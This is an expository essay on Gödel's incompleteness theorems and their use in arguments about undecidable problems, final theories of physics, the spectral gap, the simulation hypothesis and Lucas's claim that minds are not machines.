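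Logicians also have few ways of showing that a statement about whole numbers is undecidable in ZFC. Cohen's forcing has produced hundreds of results about infinite sets, but it never changes which arithmetical statements are true, so it cannot show that one of them is undecidable. The usual alternative is to show that a statement implies the consistency of ZFC, as Friedman did with his examples, but there is no obvious reason why every undecidable statement in number theory should imply it.

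Undecidable questions are probably rarer in journals than among mathematical questions in general, because mathematicians prefer questions that existing methods might answer. Friedman says that they have also learned to avoid raising new questions about arbitrary infinite sets, because so many of these turned out to be undecidable.

The busy beaver problem is less exposed to this bias because it includes every machine of a given size. All the five-state machines turned out to be decidable. Of roughly 33 billion six-state machines, Blanchard and colleagues had about 1,214 left to settle in 2025, or one in 27 million. Most of the others behave in simple ways that no mathematician would bother to study, so this low rate is probably a poor guide to the problems people find interesting. But the few that remain, such as Antihydra, pose questions that look very much like ordinary number theory.

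## Does incompleteness rule out a final theory of physics?

A *final theory*, or theory of everything, would be a set of fundamental laws that covers every particle and force and does not follow from any deeper laws. Physics needs far less mathematics than ZFC provides, but it can hardly do without arithmetic, so a final theory written as a formal system would presumably contain enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems to apply. Freeman Dyson and Stanley Jaki both started from this premise but drew different conclusions.

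Barrow questions Dyson and Jaki's premise. He suggests that the deep structure of the universe might need only addition, or only geometry, in which case its theory could be complete. This is possible, but physics as we know it is not that simple. Tarski's complete theory of the real numbers does not include the sine function, which physicists use to describe waves. With sine added, the theory can define the whole numbers, because x is a whole number exactly when sin(πx) is zero, and it becomes incomplete. So Dyson and Jaki's premise is reasonable.

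### Dyson's argument from the first theorem

In his 1988 book *Infinite in All Directions*, Dyson still only hoped that physics was inexhaustible. He wrote, in a passage reproduced by the quotation site WIST (2022), that if a finite set of equations could describe all of physical reality, he would feel that the Creator had been "uncharacteristically lacking in imagination".

By 2004 Dyson had an argument, which he made in a review of *The Fabric of the Cosmos* by the string theorist Brian Greene. The two had debated the question "When will we know it all?" at the 2001 World Economic Forum, where Greene answered "Soon" and Dyson answered "Never". (Greene later wrote to The New York Review of Books that he had claimed only that the search for the basic constituents and laws might one day end.) In the review, which Feferman quotes, Dyson argued that physics has only finitely many laws and that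 these "include the rules for doing mathematics". He concluded that Gödel's theorem therefore applies to them and that physics, like mathematics, is inexhaustible.

### Jaki's argument from the second theorem

Jaki had connected Gödel with physics much earlier, in a passage from *The Relevance of Physics* (1966) that Neidhardt (1983) reprints in *The Open-Endedness of Scientific Truth*. Jaki describes Einstein's view that physicists must always be ready to change the axioms of physics to fit the facts. He then writes that Gödel's theorem "casts the shadow of judicious doubt" on whether this effort can ultimately succeed.

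Jaki is more definite in a 2004 essay, *A Late Awakening to Gödel in Physics*. He argues that no system of mathematics that includes arithmetic can contain a proof of its own consistency, and that every advanced physical theory includes such a system. He concludes that no final theory can be necessarily true, at least in its mathematical part. This argument relies on Gödel's second theorem, although Jaki calls it "incompleteness". In another essay, which the Vatican Observatory quotes, he defines incompleteness as the lack of an internal consistency proof.

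The 2004 essay describes a panel in October 1976 at Gustavus Adolphus College in Minnesota, where Jaki sat with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, Steven Weinberg, Hilary Putnam and two others. According to Jaki, Gell-Mann told an audience of two thousand that he would have a final theory of fundamental particles within three months, or certainly within three years. Jaki replied that even if he did, he could never be sure it was final. Gell-Mann asked why not, and Jaki said, "Because of Gödel's theorem." "Whose theorem?" asked Gell-Mann, and Jaki had to spell the name.

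A month later, Jaki heard that Gell-Mann had since given a lecture in Chicago citing Gödel and warning that nobody could formulate a final theory. Jaki thought this was wrong too. He believed physicists could formulate such a theory, and that it might explain every known phenomenon, but that they could not know rigorously that it was final. This was a weaker claim than Dyson's, who denied that a final theory was possible.

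Jaki cared about this for religious reasons. He believed that the universe is *contingent*, meaning that it did not have to exist or to be as it is, and that God freely chose to create it. Einstein had wondered whether God had any choice, and Jaki says Einstein hoped not. Some physicists still wanted a theory that would fix every constant of nature and so show that the universe could not have been different. Jaki thought Gödel's theorem made this impossible. He said the theorem prevents anyone from using a physical theory to argue against contingency, but leaves open whether God created the universe.

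### Undecided arithmetic is not missing physics

In a letter of July 2004, Feferman accepted Dyson's premise that if the laws of physics form a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, that system leaves some arithmetical statements undecided. But he wrote that this "tells us nothing about the specifically physical laws", which could still be complete. He later quoted the logician Torkel Franzén's joke that nothing in the incompleteness theorem excludes "a complete theory of stars, ghosts and cats", as long as its statements about them can't be interpreted as statements about whole numbers.

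In the same issue of The New York Review of Books, Dyson conceded that the case for an inexhaustible science does not depend on Gödel. He dropped that argument but still held that science is inexhaustible.

Arithmetic and physics are somewhat more connected than Feferman's reply suggests. Suppose the final theory is a formal system F, and someone builds a computer to search for a proof of 0 = 1 in F. If F is consistent, the computer will never find one, however much time and memory it has. This is a fact about a physical object, and F cannot prove it. So the theory can leave some physical predictions undecided, at least about idealised machines that run forever.

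Martin Davis, one of the logicians behind the theorem on undecidable equations, gave a reply to Fallis that also covers this case. Fallis had found Dyson's argument strange coming from someone who insisted that theories make testable predictions. Davis wrote that undecided statements would only show how difficult it is to draw consequences from the theory. He compared this to the three-body problem, the difficulty of working out how three objects move under each other's gravity, which nobody thinks makes Newton's theory of gravitation incomplete. He added that a stronger logic would settle each undecided statement, so physicists would not need a new law of nature.

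Others have read Gödel as guaranteeing new laws. Neidhardt quotes the claim that anyone who wonders whether physicists have found all the fundamental laws can be sure that there is "at least one more". This confuses leaving a statement undecided with making a false prediction. Barrow mentions some early theories that unified the forces of particle physics and implied that neutrinos have no mass. Physicists had to change those theories when experiments showed that neutrinos do have mass. Only an experiment could reveal the error, and Gödel's theorem does not guarantee that there will always be another error of this kind to find.

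### Physicists in the Game of Life

The computer scientist John McCarthy gave a counterexample to Dyson in the discussion that Fallis had started. It uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on an infinite grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. The only rules are that, at every step, a live cell survives if exactly two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

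Some patterns in Life work as general-purpose computers, and some can reproduce themselves. McCarthy therefore imagined physicists who are patterns in Life. They could discover, "or at least conjecture", that their world follows Conway's rules. Their fundamental physics would then be finished, but their mathematics could be the same as ours and just as inexhaustible.

Gödel's theorem applies fully in the world of Life. One can design a pattern that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC and stops changing if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the pattern keeps changing forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. Nothing is missing from the laws, though, because anyone can work out the next step by counting neighbours. Life therefore shows that a world can have a final theory even though some questions about that world are undecidable in any given formal system. McCarthy claimed only that our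 own physics might be exhaustible.

### Hawking's observers inside the universe

In 1980, Stephen Hawking suggested that theoretical physics might reach its goal of a final theory by the end of the century (quoted in Luminet, 2008, *Is Science Nearing Its Limits?*). In July 2002, at a celebration of the centenary of the physicist Paul Dirac's birth, he announced that he had changed his mind. In *Godel and the End of Physics*, Hawking (2002) defined a complete theory as a set of rules that would, at least in principle, let us predict the future as accurately as we like from the state of the universe at one time.

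Stephen Hawking first tried to connect Gödel to physics through Goldbach's conjecture. He asked whether an even number of wooden blocks can always be divided into two piles, neither of which can be arranged in a rectangle, meaning that each pile has a prime number of blocks. He then set the example aside because, for any particular number of blocks, a finite number of trials gives the answer.

Hawking's main argument was that "we are not angels, who view the universe from the outside". We and our theories are part of the universe we describe, so a physical theory refers to itself, as Gödel's sentence does. To support this, he pointed out that black holes limit how much information a region of space can hold. Storing information takes particles, which have energy and therefore mass, and too much mass in one place collapses into a black hole. The limit is proportional to the area of the region's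 boundary. A quantum theory normally assigns a value to the wave function at every point of space, which would take an infinite density of information. Without those values, Hawking said, nobody can predict the future with unlimited accuracy.

The black hole limit may be important, but it comes from gravity and quantum theory rather than from logic. Hawking himself called the connection with Gödel an analogy. The limit also concerns what observers can store and predict rather than what the laws determine. Physicists inside the Game of Life could not store a full record of their world in one small part of it either, yet their laws would still be complete. Hawking was right that existing theories do not properly account for the black hole limit. That gives physicists a reason to look for a better theory, but it does not show that the search will never end.

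In *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and universal physics theories*, Ben-Ya'acov (2019) develops Hawking's idea into a stronger claim. He argues that a theory of the whole universe must include its observers and so must refer to itself. He concludes that it must be incomplete, and therefore cannot determine everything that happens. The last step is mistaken. In Life, the physicists belong to the world they study, and the theory of that world is incomplete in Gödel's sense, but each state still determines the next. Incompleteness also doesn't depend on self-reference, because the proof from the halting problem establishes it without any sentence that refers to itself.

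Hawking ended the lecture almost as cheerfully as Dyson. He said he was now glad that the search for understanding would never end, since "without it, we would stagnate".

### Does Jaki need Gödel?

The example of Life undermines Jaki's conclusion less than it undermines Dyson's. McCarthy's physicists can "at least conjecture" the right rules, but they cannot prove that their world will follow them tomorrow. Their uncertainty comes from having seen only part of their world, not from incompleteness.

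Euclidean geometry is a good test of whether Gödel's theorems matter for a final theory of physics. For more than two thousand years, people took it to be a necessary truth about space. Gödel's theorems do not apply to its elementary part, which Tarski showed to be complete and which logicians can prove consistent by elementary means. Jaki says a physical theory cannot have these properties. But according to general relativity, real space is not Euclidean. Barrow notes that the non-Euclidean geometries are complete as well. Physicists cannot use logic to choose between these geometries, so they have to measure space.

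A consistency proof would therefore not show that a theory is true of the world, let alone that the world had to be that way. To show that it had to be, someone would have to rule out every other possible world. Conway's rules describe one such world in a few lines, and it's hard to see how anyone could show that a world like that is impossible.

Jaki also assumes that a theory cannot be necessarily true if it cannot prove its own consistency. But PA does not prove Con(PA), and most philosophers would say that Con(PA) could not have been false, because facts about whole numbers are the same in every possible world. The lack of a proof within a system does not make anything contingent.

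Jaki briefly gives a better argument near the end of the same essay. "Apart from Gödel's theorem", he writes, no theory can guarantee that physicists will never discover something essentially new. He reports that Weinberg had made a similar point, that a physicist can never be sure of having all the experimental data. This argument is enough to show that nobody could know for certain that a theory was final, and it also applies to theories that contain no arithmetic.

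Feferman concluded in 2006 that Gödel's theorem is "neither here nor there" for the fundamental laws of physics, and he was right about both Dyson's argument and Jaki's. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness (2026)* likewise argues that incompleteness does not affect Hilbert's other project, finding axioms for individual physical theories, because physicists can choose different axioms if the first ones fail to prove a result they need.

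### Laws and outcomes

Barrow accepts that Gödel's theorem may matter to physics in another way. He distinguishes the laws of nature from their *outcomes*, the events and structures that the laws produce. The laws may be few and highly symmetrical, while the outcomes are complicated and irregular. Physicists who look for fundamental laws are looking for a mathematical pattern, and Barrow sees no reason why incompleteness should hinder them. But he expects some questions about outcomes to be undecidable.

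One of Barrow's examples comes from the Brazilian mathematicians Newton da Costa and Francisco Doria. A ball at the bottom of a bowl is in stable equilibrium because it returns there after a small push, whereas a needle balanced on its point falls over. Da Costa and Doria showed that no general procedure can decide from a system's equations whether its equilibrium is stable. But the undecidable cases involve very large numbers of interacting forces, and Barrow wrote that none had come up in a real physical problem.

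General relativity provides another example. Physicists who solve Einstein's equations have to check whether their solution is new or a known one in different notation. No procedure can do this in every case, but in practice the check has always given an answer after a few steps.

### The spectral gap

The best-known undecidable outcome concerns a material's *spectral gap*, the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next-lowest. If a large piece of material has a gap, a disturbance must supply at least that much energy to have an effect, while in a gapless material arbitrarily small amounts are enough. The distinction matters because a material's gap closes when it goes through certain changes of phase.

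Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015) that no algorithm can decide in general which materials have a gap. They considered a square grid of identical particles that interact only with their immediate neighbours. The interaction is the same along all the rows and the same along all the columns, so a few finite tables of numbers describe the material completely. The question is whether, as the grid grows without limit, the gap stays above some fixed size or the energy levels above the lowest merge into a continuous range.

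For every whole number n, they construct a material that is gapped if a certain computer program stops on input n and gapless if it runs forever. The program can simulate any other program, so an algorithm that recognised gaps would solve the halting problem. The construction has four steps:

1. Choose the interactions so that the lowest-energy state of a row of particles encodes the program's entire run, with all its steps in superposition.
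2. Add a small energy cost for the step at which the program stops. The lowest energy is now slightly higher if the program stops, but for a single run this difference shrinks towards zero as the grid grows.
3. Make the particles also form a pattern of tiles that never repeats but contains squares of many sizes, each with its own copy of the run along one edge. If the program stops, the number of squares large enough to show it grows with the area of the grid, and their costs add up without limit. If it never stops, the total stays at or below zero.
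4. Combine this system with a known gapless material and add one separate state of energy zero. If the program stops, the costs push all the other levels far above this state, which leaves a gap of at least 1. If it does not, the continuous range starts right at the bottom.

As with the halting problem, it follows that for any consistent formal system for mathematics, there is some material of this kind that the system cannot prove gapped or gapless.

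Anyone who studies one of these materials knows all its interactions and the relevant quantum mechanics, so the laws are not in doubt. The undecidable question is whether those laws give the material a gap, and it arises only for an infinitely large grid. Every real sample is finite, and a computer could calculate the gap for any finite grid, given enough time.

The theorem also does not show that any question physicists were already asking is undecidable. Physicists have proved that certain chains of particles have a gap and that others do not. The related Yang–Mills mass gap problem, which concerns the strong nuclear force, is still open. Cubitt and colleagues mention it as a famous spectral gap problem, but their proof gives no reason to think that it is undecidable.

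The undecidability may also be fragile. Researchers extended the result to one-dimensional chains, using markers that divide the chain into segments, each with its own copy of the computation. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) adds a tiny energy penalty for each marker. In the original chain, each segment lowers the energy slightly, by an amount that shrinks extremely fast as segments get longer. Beyond a certain length, this amount is smaller than the penalty, however small the penalty is, so the chain no longer forms segments longer than that. Whether there is a gap then becomes decidable, because it is enough to check chains up to a fixed length, which depends on the size of the penalty but not on the program's input.

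Real materials always have small imperfections, so this is a reason to doubt that anyone could build such a chain and keep its undecidability. But the proof covers only this construction and this kind of disturbance, so some other undecidable material might be more robust.

### The revival of 2025

Faizal, Krauss and two other physicists (2025) go further than Dyson or Jaki. In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, they argue that a theory of everything based purely on algorithms is impossible, and that the universe therefore cannot be a computer simulation.

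Faizal and colleagues treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a consistent formal system that contains arithmetic, has a finite or mechanically listable set of axioms, and is supposed to predict all physical phenomena. By Gödel's first theorem, there are true statements that this system cannot prove. Faizal and colleagues say that these statements correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic states of particular black holes, but they do not derive this correspondence. Gödel's theorem provides an undecided statement about whole numbers, and the Game of Life shows that such statements can exist without any gap in the laws.

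They also rely on a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which they state incorrectly. The *complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Chaitin showed that a consistent formal system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain limit. Faizal and colleagues say that the system can't decide any *sentence* whose own complexity is above the limit. This is false, because even a very weak system proves "n = n" for every whole number n, including numbers that only an enormous program can print.

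They propose a "Meta-Theory of Everything" to fill the gaps. It adds a predicate T, for "true", with axioms that no machine can list. These axioms are supposed to pick out truths that the original system cannot prove. But nobody can check a proof in a system whose axioms no machine can recognise, so the meta-theory would not help a physicist predict anything. They cite Lucas and Penrose to argue that people can reach such truths anyway, but most logicians reject Lucas's and Penrose's arguments.

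They say that undecidable problems in physics, such as the spectral gap, already provide empirical support for their view. But undecidability is a property of infinite families of questions. For any single material, the answer is either "gapped" or "gapless", and a one-line program can print the right word, even if nobody knows which it is. So no experiment on one material could reveal a fact that no algorithm can produce.

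Their argument about simulation has drawn the most criticism. They reason that a simulation runs on an algorithm, that no algorithm captures all the truths about the universe, and that the simulation hypothesis is therefore "logically impossible". In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) says their main mistake is to confuse proving things about a system with running it. He also uses Life to show the difference. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary pattern in Life will ever settle down, but an ordinary computer can easily run Life because it only has to apply the rules at each step. The commenter djbinder makes the same objection in an online discussion, *Universe can't be a simulation? (2025)*.

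This objection defeats the argument, but it does not show that anyone could simulate our universe. Ruling out simulating it would require evidence that nature does something no computer can calculate, even approximately. Redden points out that there is no such evidence.

Some mathematical results show what an uncomputable physical process might look like. Barrow describes how Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards studied the wave equation and found that a wave can develop in a way no computer can calculate if its starting shape is not smooth enough. If physicists found a real wave like that, they would have a much better argument against simulation than Gödel's theorem provides.

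## Does Lucas's argument show that a mind is not a machine?

Faizal and colleagues cited J. R. Lucas because their argument depends on people being able to reach truths that no algorithm can produce. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, argued for this in a talk to the Oxford Philosophical Society in October 1959 and published the argument two years later. He was arguing against *mechanism*, the thesis that a computing machine could match the human mind, or at least its mathematical output, and he was not the first to use Gödel's theorem to do so.

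### Turing's mathematical objection

Turing (1950) expected several objections to the idea that machines can think, and he called one of them the "mathematical objection". He imagined an interrogator who puts yes-or-no questions to a digital computer. The interrogator describes some machine and asks, "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" If the described machine is related to the computer in a certain simple way, the computer answers wrongly or not at all. People who raise the objection infer that machines have a limitation that the human intellect does not.

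Turing argued that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of the limits that apply to machines. He admitted that we feel superior when a machine gives a wrong answer, but he pointed out that we often give wrong answers ourselves. Each success is also only a "petty triumph" over one machine, and another machine may get the same question right.

Turing had made a related point in a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." The theorems about machines restrict those that never give a wrong answer. A machine that sometimes guesses can answer every question, but will get some wrong. In 1950 he distinguished "errors of functioning", such as an electrical fault, from "errors of conclusion", when a machine that is working perfectly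 prints something false. A machine that generalises from experience will occasionally make errors of conclusion while following its program exactly.

Ernest Nagel and James R. Newman were more sympathetic to the objection. In *Gödel's Proof* (1958), their popular account of the theorem, they wrote that the brain seems to embody rules far more powerful than those of any machine yet conceived. The philosopher Hilary Putnam called this a misapplication of Gödel's theorem, "pure and simple". Nagel and Newman replied that Putnam dogmatically assumed that a machine could construct every consistency proof a person could. Krajewski (2020) recounts this exchange in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* and concludes that people's verdicts on such arguments may depend on whether they already believe that machines can imitate everything a mind does.

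### Lucas's argument

Nagel and Newman had hedged by speaking of the machines of their own day. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, meant every possible machine. His argument has seven steps:

1. A machine has a definite, finite number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation. The statements it can produce as true are therefore the theorems of a formal system.
2. A machine that models the mind must produce truths of arithmetic, because minds do.
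3. It must also be consistent. An inconsistent machine could produce any statement whatever, and minds are more selective than that.
4. By Gödel's first theorem, the machine's system has a Gödel sentence G, which the machine cannot produce as true.
5. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G is true.
6. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of that person's mind.
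7. The same reasoning works for any machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas allowed the machine to make random choices, for instance by counting how many radium atoms in a container have decayed in the past half-minute. This does not affect his argument, because the machine may choose at random only among valid steps, and the formal system already includes all of them.

Lucas granted that machines do many things better than minds, and that the question they fail on is a "niggling, even trivial" one. He did not say that minds are better, only that a mind and a machine are not the same, and a single difference is enough to show that.

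Lucas claimed that for each machine he could produce some truth that defeats it, not that one truth would defeat every machine. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no number is larger than all of them. This distinction is his answer to Turing's remark about petty triumphs. A mechanist has to maintain that the mind is equivalent to some particular machine, so Lucas needs to defeat only the one the mechanist chooses.

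### Three rounds with Peano arithmetic

Lucas described the argument as a game in which the mechanist moves first. The mechanist names a specific machine as a model of Lucas's mind, and Lucas tries to produce an arithmetical truth that the machine cannot prove.

Suppose the mechanist begins with a machine that lists the theorems of PA. Lucas replies with the Gödel sentence of PA, which is true if PA is consistent, and he has good reason to believe PA is consistent. So he succeeds in showing that the mind of someone who accepts PA's consistency is not a machine that proves only the theorems of PA.

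The mechanist now adds that Gödel sentence to the axioms and names the improved machine. Lucas points out that this is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. If the old axioms and the added sentence are true, the new system is consistent, so Lucas can assert the new Gödel sentence as well.

In the third round the mechanist gives the machine what Lucas calls a "Gödelizing operator", a rule that adds the Gödel sentence of the system so far, then the Gödel sentence of the result, and so on without end. The machine now proves every answer that Lucas could give by repeating his earlier move, and its theorems are those of PA_ω, which adds infinitely many consistency statements to PA. But a machine can contain infinitely many axioms only if some finite rule generates them. Lucas uses that rule to construct the Gödel sentence of the whole system and wins again.

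Lucas concluded that the mind "always has the last word". For each of these three machines, he could produce a true sentence that the machine could not prove. To do so, he relied on a recipe for writing down the Gödel sentence, which a computer could also follow, and on having reason to believe that each machine was consistent. That belief was easy to justify because all three machines were extensions of PA with only true axioms. A mechanist could choose a machine whose consistency is harder to justify.

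### How does Lucas know that the machine is consistent?

Lucas first tried the argument on Putnam in a bar in Princeton, and Putnam raised the objection that it has faced ever since, which he published in 1960. Lucas and the machine can both prove that *if* the machine is consistent, then G is true. To outdo the machine, Lucas has to know that it is consistent, and Putnam saw no reason to think that Lucas can always know this.

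In a 1996 talk, printed as *The Gödelian Argument* (Lucas, 2003), Lucas took up the question of who could know that arithmetic is consistent and answered, "Well, Gentzen for a start". Gentzen's proof uses a principle from outside PA, and Lucas said that people are free to use such principles. This is a good answer for PA, but it does not help with an arbitrary machine, because step 7 of the argument requires Lucas to succeed against every consistent machine.

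A mechanist could, for example, name a machine that checks the even numbers greater than 2 in order. Each time a number is the sum of two primes, the machine adds another axiom of PA to its list. If a number is not such a sum, it adds the axiom 0 = 1. Throughout, it prints whatever follows from the axioms listed so far. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, this machine proves exactly the theorems of PA. If the conjecture is false, the machine is inconsistent and its Gödel sentence is false. Lucas can write down the Gödel sentence, but he can't properly assert it until somebody has proved Goldbach's conjecture.

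Krajewski gives a less artificial example, a set theory called NF that the American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. In 2020 nobody knew whether it was consistent. "Standing outside" the system, as Lucas puts it, did not help the logicians who spent decades on the problem. Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw have since proved NF consistent with a long and intricate argument, which they checked using the proof assistant Lean.

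Lucas's main reply was that the mechanist, not Lucas, must vouch for a machine's consistency before anyone takes it seriously as a model of the mind. He set this out in a retrospect for a 1990 conference on Turing, printed as *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (Lucas, 2003). If the mechanist cannot vouch for the machine's consistency, Lucas rejects it as a model. If the mechanist can, Lucas may take the mechanist's word for it, assert G, and reject the machine because it cannot prove G.

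In an even shorter version, Lucas asks the mechanist whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence, G. If the answer is yes, the machine is inconsistent. If the answer is no, there is at least one statement it does not prove, so it must be consistent, and G is true. Lucas says that a mechanist who doesn't know the answer "has not done his home-work properly".

This logic is correct, but it changes what the argument is about. Mechanism is a thesis about what minds are, and it could be true even if no mechanist can vouch for the consistency of the right machine. Someone who named that machine without knowing whether it was consistent would lose Lucas's game but be right about the mind. Krajewski adds that no program can list all the consistent machines and only those. A mechanist who could vouch for every consistent machine and no inconsistent one would therefore already have powers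 that no machine has, and Lucas set out to prove that minds have such powers.

Taking the mechanist's word that M is consistent also gives Lucas an unfair advantage. *Lucas Against Mechanism II*, the philosopher David Lewis's second paper on Lucas's argument, describes Lucas as ready to refute any sufficiently specific accusation that he is a machine. Lucas restates the resulting objection clearly in his rejoinder. The arithmetic Lucas would ordinarily produce differs from the arithmetic he produces when someone accuses him of being machine M, and the same distinction applies to M. When Lucas hears "you are M, and M is consistent", he gains a premise from which G follows. A fair comparison would give M the same premise, and M could then derive G as well.

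In the 1961 paper, Lucas answers that a machine cannot take its own performance into account "without thereby becoming a different machine", whereas a conscious being can reflect on itself and remain the same. But a computer that receives new data goes on running the same program. If learning something does not turn Lucas into a different person, it is hard to see why it should turn M into a different machine.

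### Might the mind be inconsistent?

Putnam also suggested to Lucas that human beings could be machines after all, only inconsistent ones. Gödel's theorem does not apply to inconsistent machines.

Lucas agreed that people contradict themselves, but he called these contradictions "mistakes rather than set policies" and compared them to a machine's occasional malfunctions. He thought that people give up one side of a contradiction when they notice it and are not prepared to assert just anything, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm both sides.

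Lucas considered a machine that hides its contradictions by throwing away the longer proof whenever it has proved both a statement and its negation. He found this irrational, because it means accepting a rule of inference on one occasion and refusing it on the next merely for convenience. A reasonable person who runs into a contradiction looks for the faulty axiom and rejects it for good.

These replies show that people try to be consistent, not that they succeed. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory, which seemed like common sense, turned out to contain a contradiction. Mathematicians had used it for years without concluding that 0 = 1, because nobody had yet followed the steps that lead there. An inconsistent machine that prints short proofs first might also run for a long time before printing anything absurd.

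Lucas's comparison with malfunctions also leaves out Turing's errors of conclusion, which a machine makes while working perfectly. The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that could make such errors in 1957. It would adopt unproved statements such as Goldbach's conjecture as provisional axioms and drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas answered that such a machine must proceed either at random, in which case it is no model of intelligence, or by definite rules, in which case "the Gödel method" yields a truth that the machine cannot assert.

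The second half of this answer is wrong. Consider a machine that initially accepts every universal arithmetical statement, then tests each one on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and withdraws it for good if it finds a counterexample. Its verdict on each statement changes at most once and is eventually correct. It therefore ends up accepting the Gödel sentence of every consistent system, including systems that no human will ever think of. This doesn't contradict Gödel, because no machine can list exactly the statements that this one never withdraws, so they are not the theorems of any formal system. Putnam made the general point in 1995, in a passage that Krajewski quotes, that programs that may revise their verdicts "are not of the kind to which Gödel's Theorem applies".

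Lucas could fairly object that this machine only guesses, whereas he claims to *see* that G is true. But often his evidence that a system is consistent is just that no contradiction has turned up so far. He says as much about arithmetic, which he says we believe to be consistent but might "conceivably" have formalised incorrectly.

By 1990 Lucas had come to think that his argument could not answer one form of the objection. If someone holds that the mind is a machine with an inconsistency so deep that it takes more than a lifetime to surface, then "the Gödelian argument can avail us nothing". Against this position he instead argued that mechanists offer reasons for their view, and reasons presuppose rationality, so a mechanist who has to call every mind inconsistent can't make a rational case for anything. This seems too strong, because the mathematicians who worked with naive set theory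 had inconsistent beliefs about sets and still proved theorems that have survived. Krajewski, who rejects Lucas's argument, agrees with him that a hopelessly inconsistent mind is implausible, but denies that anyone can rule it out with certainty.

### The sentence that Lucas cannot assert

In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply in the same journal, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley objected to settling the matter by what looked like a "logical conjuring-trick", though he wrote that he did not maintain that mechanism was true. He showed that the same argument can be turned on Lucas, with an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula."

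Suppose Lucas asserts this sentence. If it is true, he is inconsistent in asserting it, and if it is false, he has asserted a falsehood. So if Lucas is consistent and asserts only truths, he cannot assert it. The sentence is then true, and anyone else can consistently say so. Lucas's inability to assert a truth that everyone else can see does not show that he is a different kind of being from the rest of us.

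In his retrospect, Lucas says that one can dismiss the old paradox "This statement is untrue" because it refers to itself in a vicious way, whereas Gödel produced a proper formula of arithmetic. He might therefore answer that Whiteley's sentence is closer to the old paradox than to Gödel's sentence, because it depends on the English words "consistently assert", which have no exact definition. This reply has some force, because Whiteley has not found an arithmetical truth that Lucas cannot assert.

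But Whiteley's example does weaken the lesson Lucas drew from his argument. Near the end of the 1961 paper, Lucas says that presenting a machine with its Gödel sentence is in effect asking it a question about itself, and that machines fail such questions because they lack self-consciousness. A conscious mind, he says, is "already complete, and has no Achilles' heel". But Lucas is conscious and fails Whiteley's question about himself, so being unable to assert certain truths about oneself is not a sign of being a machine.

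### How far can Lucas go?

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, argued in 1967 that Lucas's game was one-upmanship. Lucas's rejoinder, *Human and Machine Logic* (2003), opens with a passage in which Good grants that, for any consistent program, a human operator can always print a theorem that the program would never print. Good calls the victory "a hollow one" because a second computer could take over the operator's job.

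Lucas answered that the second computer is also a definite machine, and so has a Gödel sentence of its own. Good and Lucas could go on like this through the infinite ordinals, which label ever stronger systems. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene had shown, however, that no program can name all the ordinals this process requires, so from time to time someone has to invent a new system of names. Douglas Hofstadter, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), concluded that human beings would eventually reach their limits too.

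In his retrospect, Lucas replied that Hofstadter had misunderstood who needs the new names. The mechanist needs them to build a machine that covers everything so far. Lucas only has to go one step further than that machine, which he said is always easy. He also thought that people invent names by ingenuity rather than by following a rule, so the lack of an algorithm need not worry them.

Lucas was right that the next step is easy to write down, but it gets harder to know that the machine he is stepping beyond is consistent. The description of a very high stage may be a program that nobody can understand. In Turing's theorem about ordinals, for example, recognising the right description can be as difficult as settling Goldbach's conjecture. Ingenuity may help people get past many machines, but Lucas has no proof that it will get them past every consistent one.

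Lewis gave the most careful version of this criticism in *Lucas Against Mechanism* (1969), where he wrote that the critics had missed something "true and important". He read Lucas as correctly defending an unusual rule of inference that may take infinitely many premises. Roughly, if all the statements in a set are true, the rule allows one to infer that the set is consistent. This can never lead from truths to a falsehood. Starting from PA and applying the rule as often as possible yields a body of truths that Lewis called "Lucas arithmetic", and no machine can list all of it.

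If Lucas could produce the whole of Lucas arithmetic, he would not be a machine, but Lewis saw no reason to think that he could. To use the rule, Lucas has to recognise from a finite description that infinitely many statements are all true. Lucas replied that he needs only one sentence of Lucas arithmetic, the one that defeats the machine the mechanist has named. That is enough to win any single round, but to be sure of winning every round, he would need to be able to recognise a suitable sentence for each consistent machine, however obscure its program.

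### Krajewski's inconsistency theorem

Stanisław Krajewski, a Polish philosopher and logician, has shown that no mechanical recipe can do this. Building on work by Hao Wang, Judson Webb and G. Lee Bowie, he considers any systematic method of beating machines, including methods that don't use Gödel's theorem.

Number all the Turing machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. The method is a rule F that takes the number n of a machine and returns an arithmetical statement F(n). Krajewski asks for very little:

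- F has a reply to every consistent machine, because any of them might be the one that matches the mind.
- If Mₙ is consistent, then Mₙ does not prove F(n). The reply need not even be true.
- A program can compute F(n) from n. Otherwise the method would presuppose the non-mechanical powers that Lucas wants to establish.

The theorem is that the replies, taken together, are inconsistent. To prove this, suppose they are consistent. Since a program can compute them, some machine M_k lists exactly these replies. M_k is consistent, so the method has a reply to it, F(k), which M_k does not prove. But F(k) is one of the replies, so it is on M_k's list. This is a contradiction, so the replies are inconsistent.

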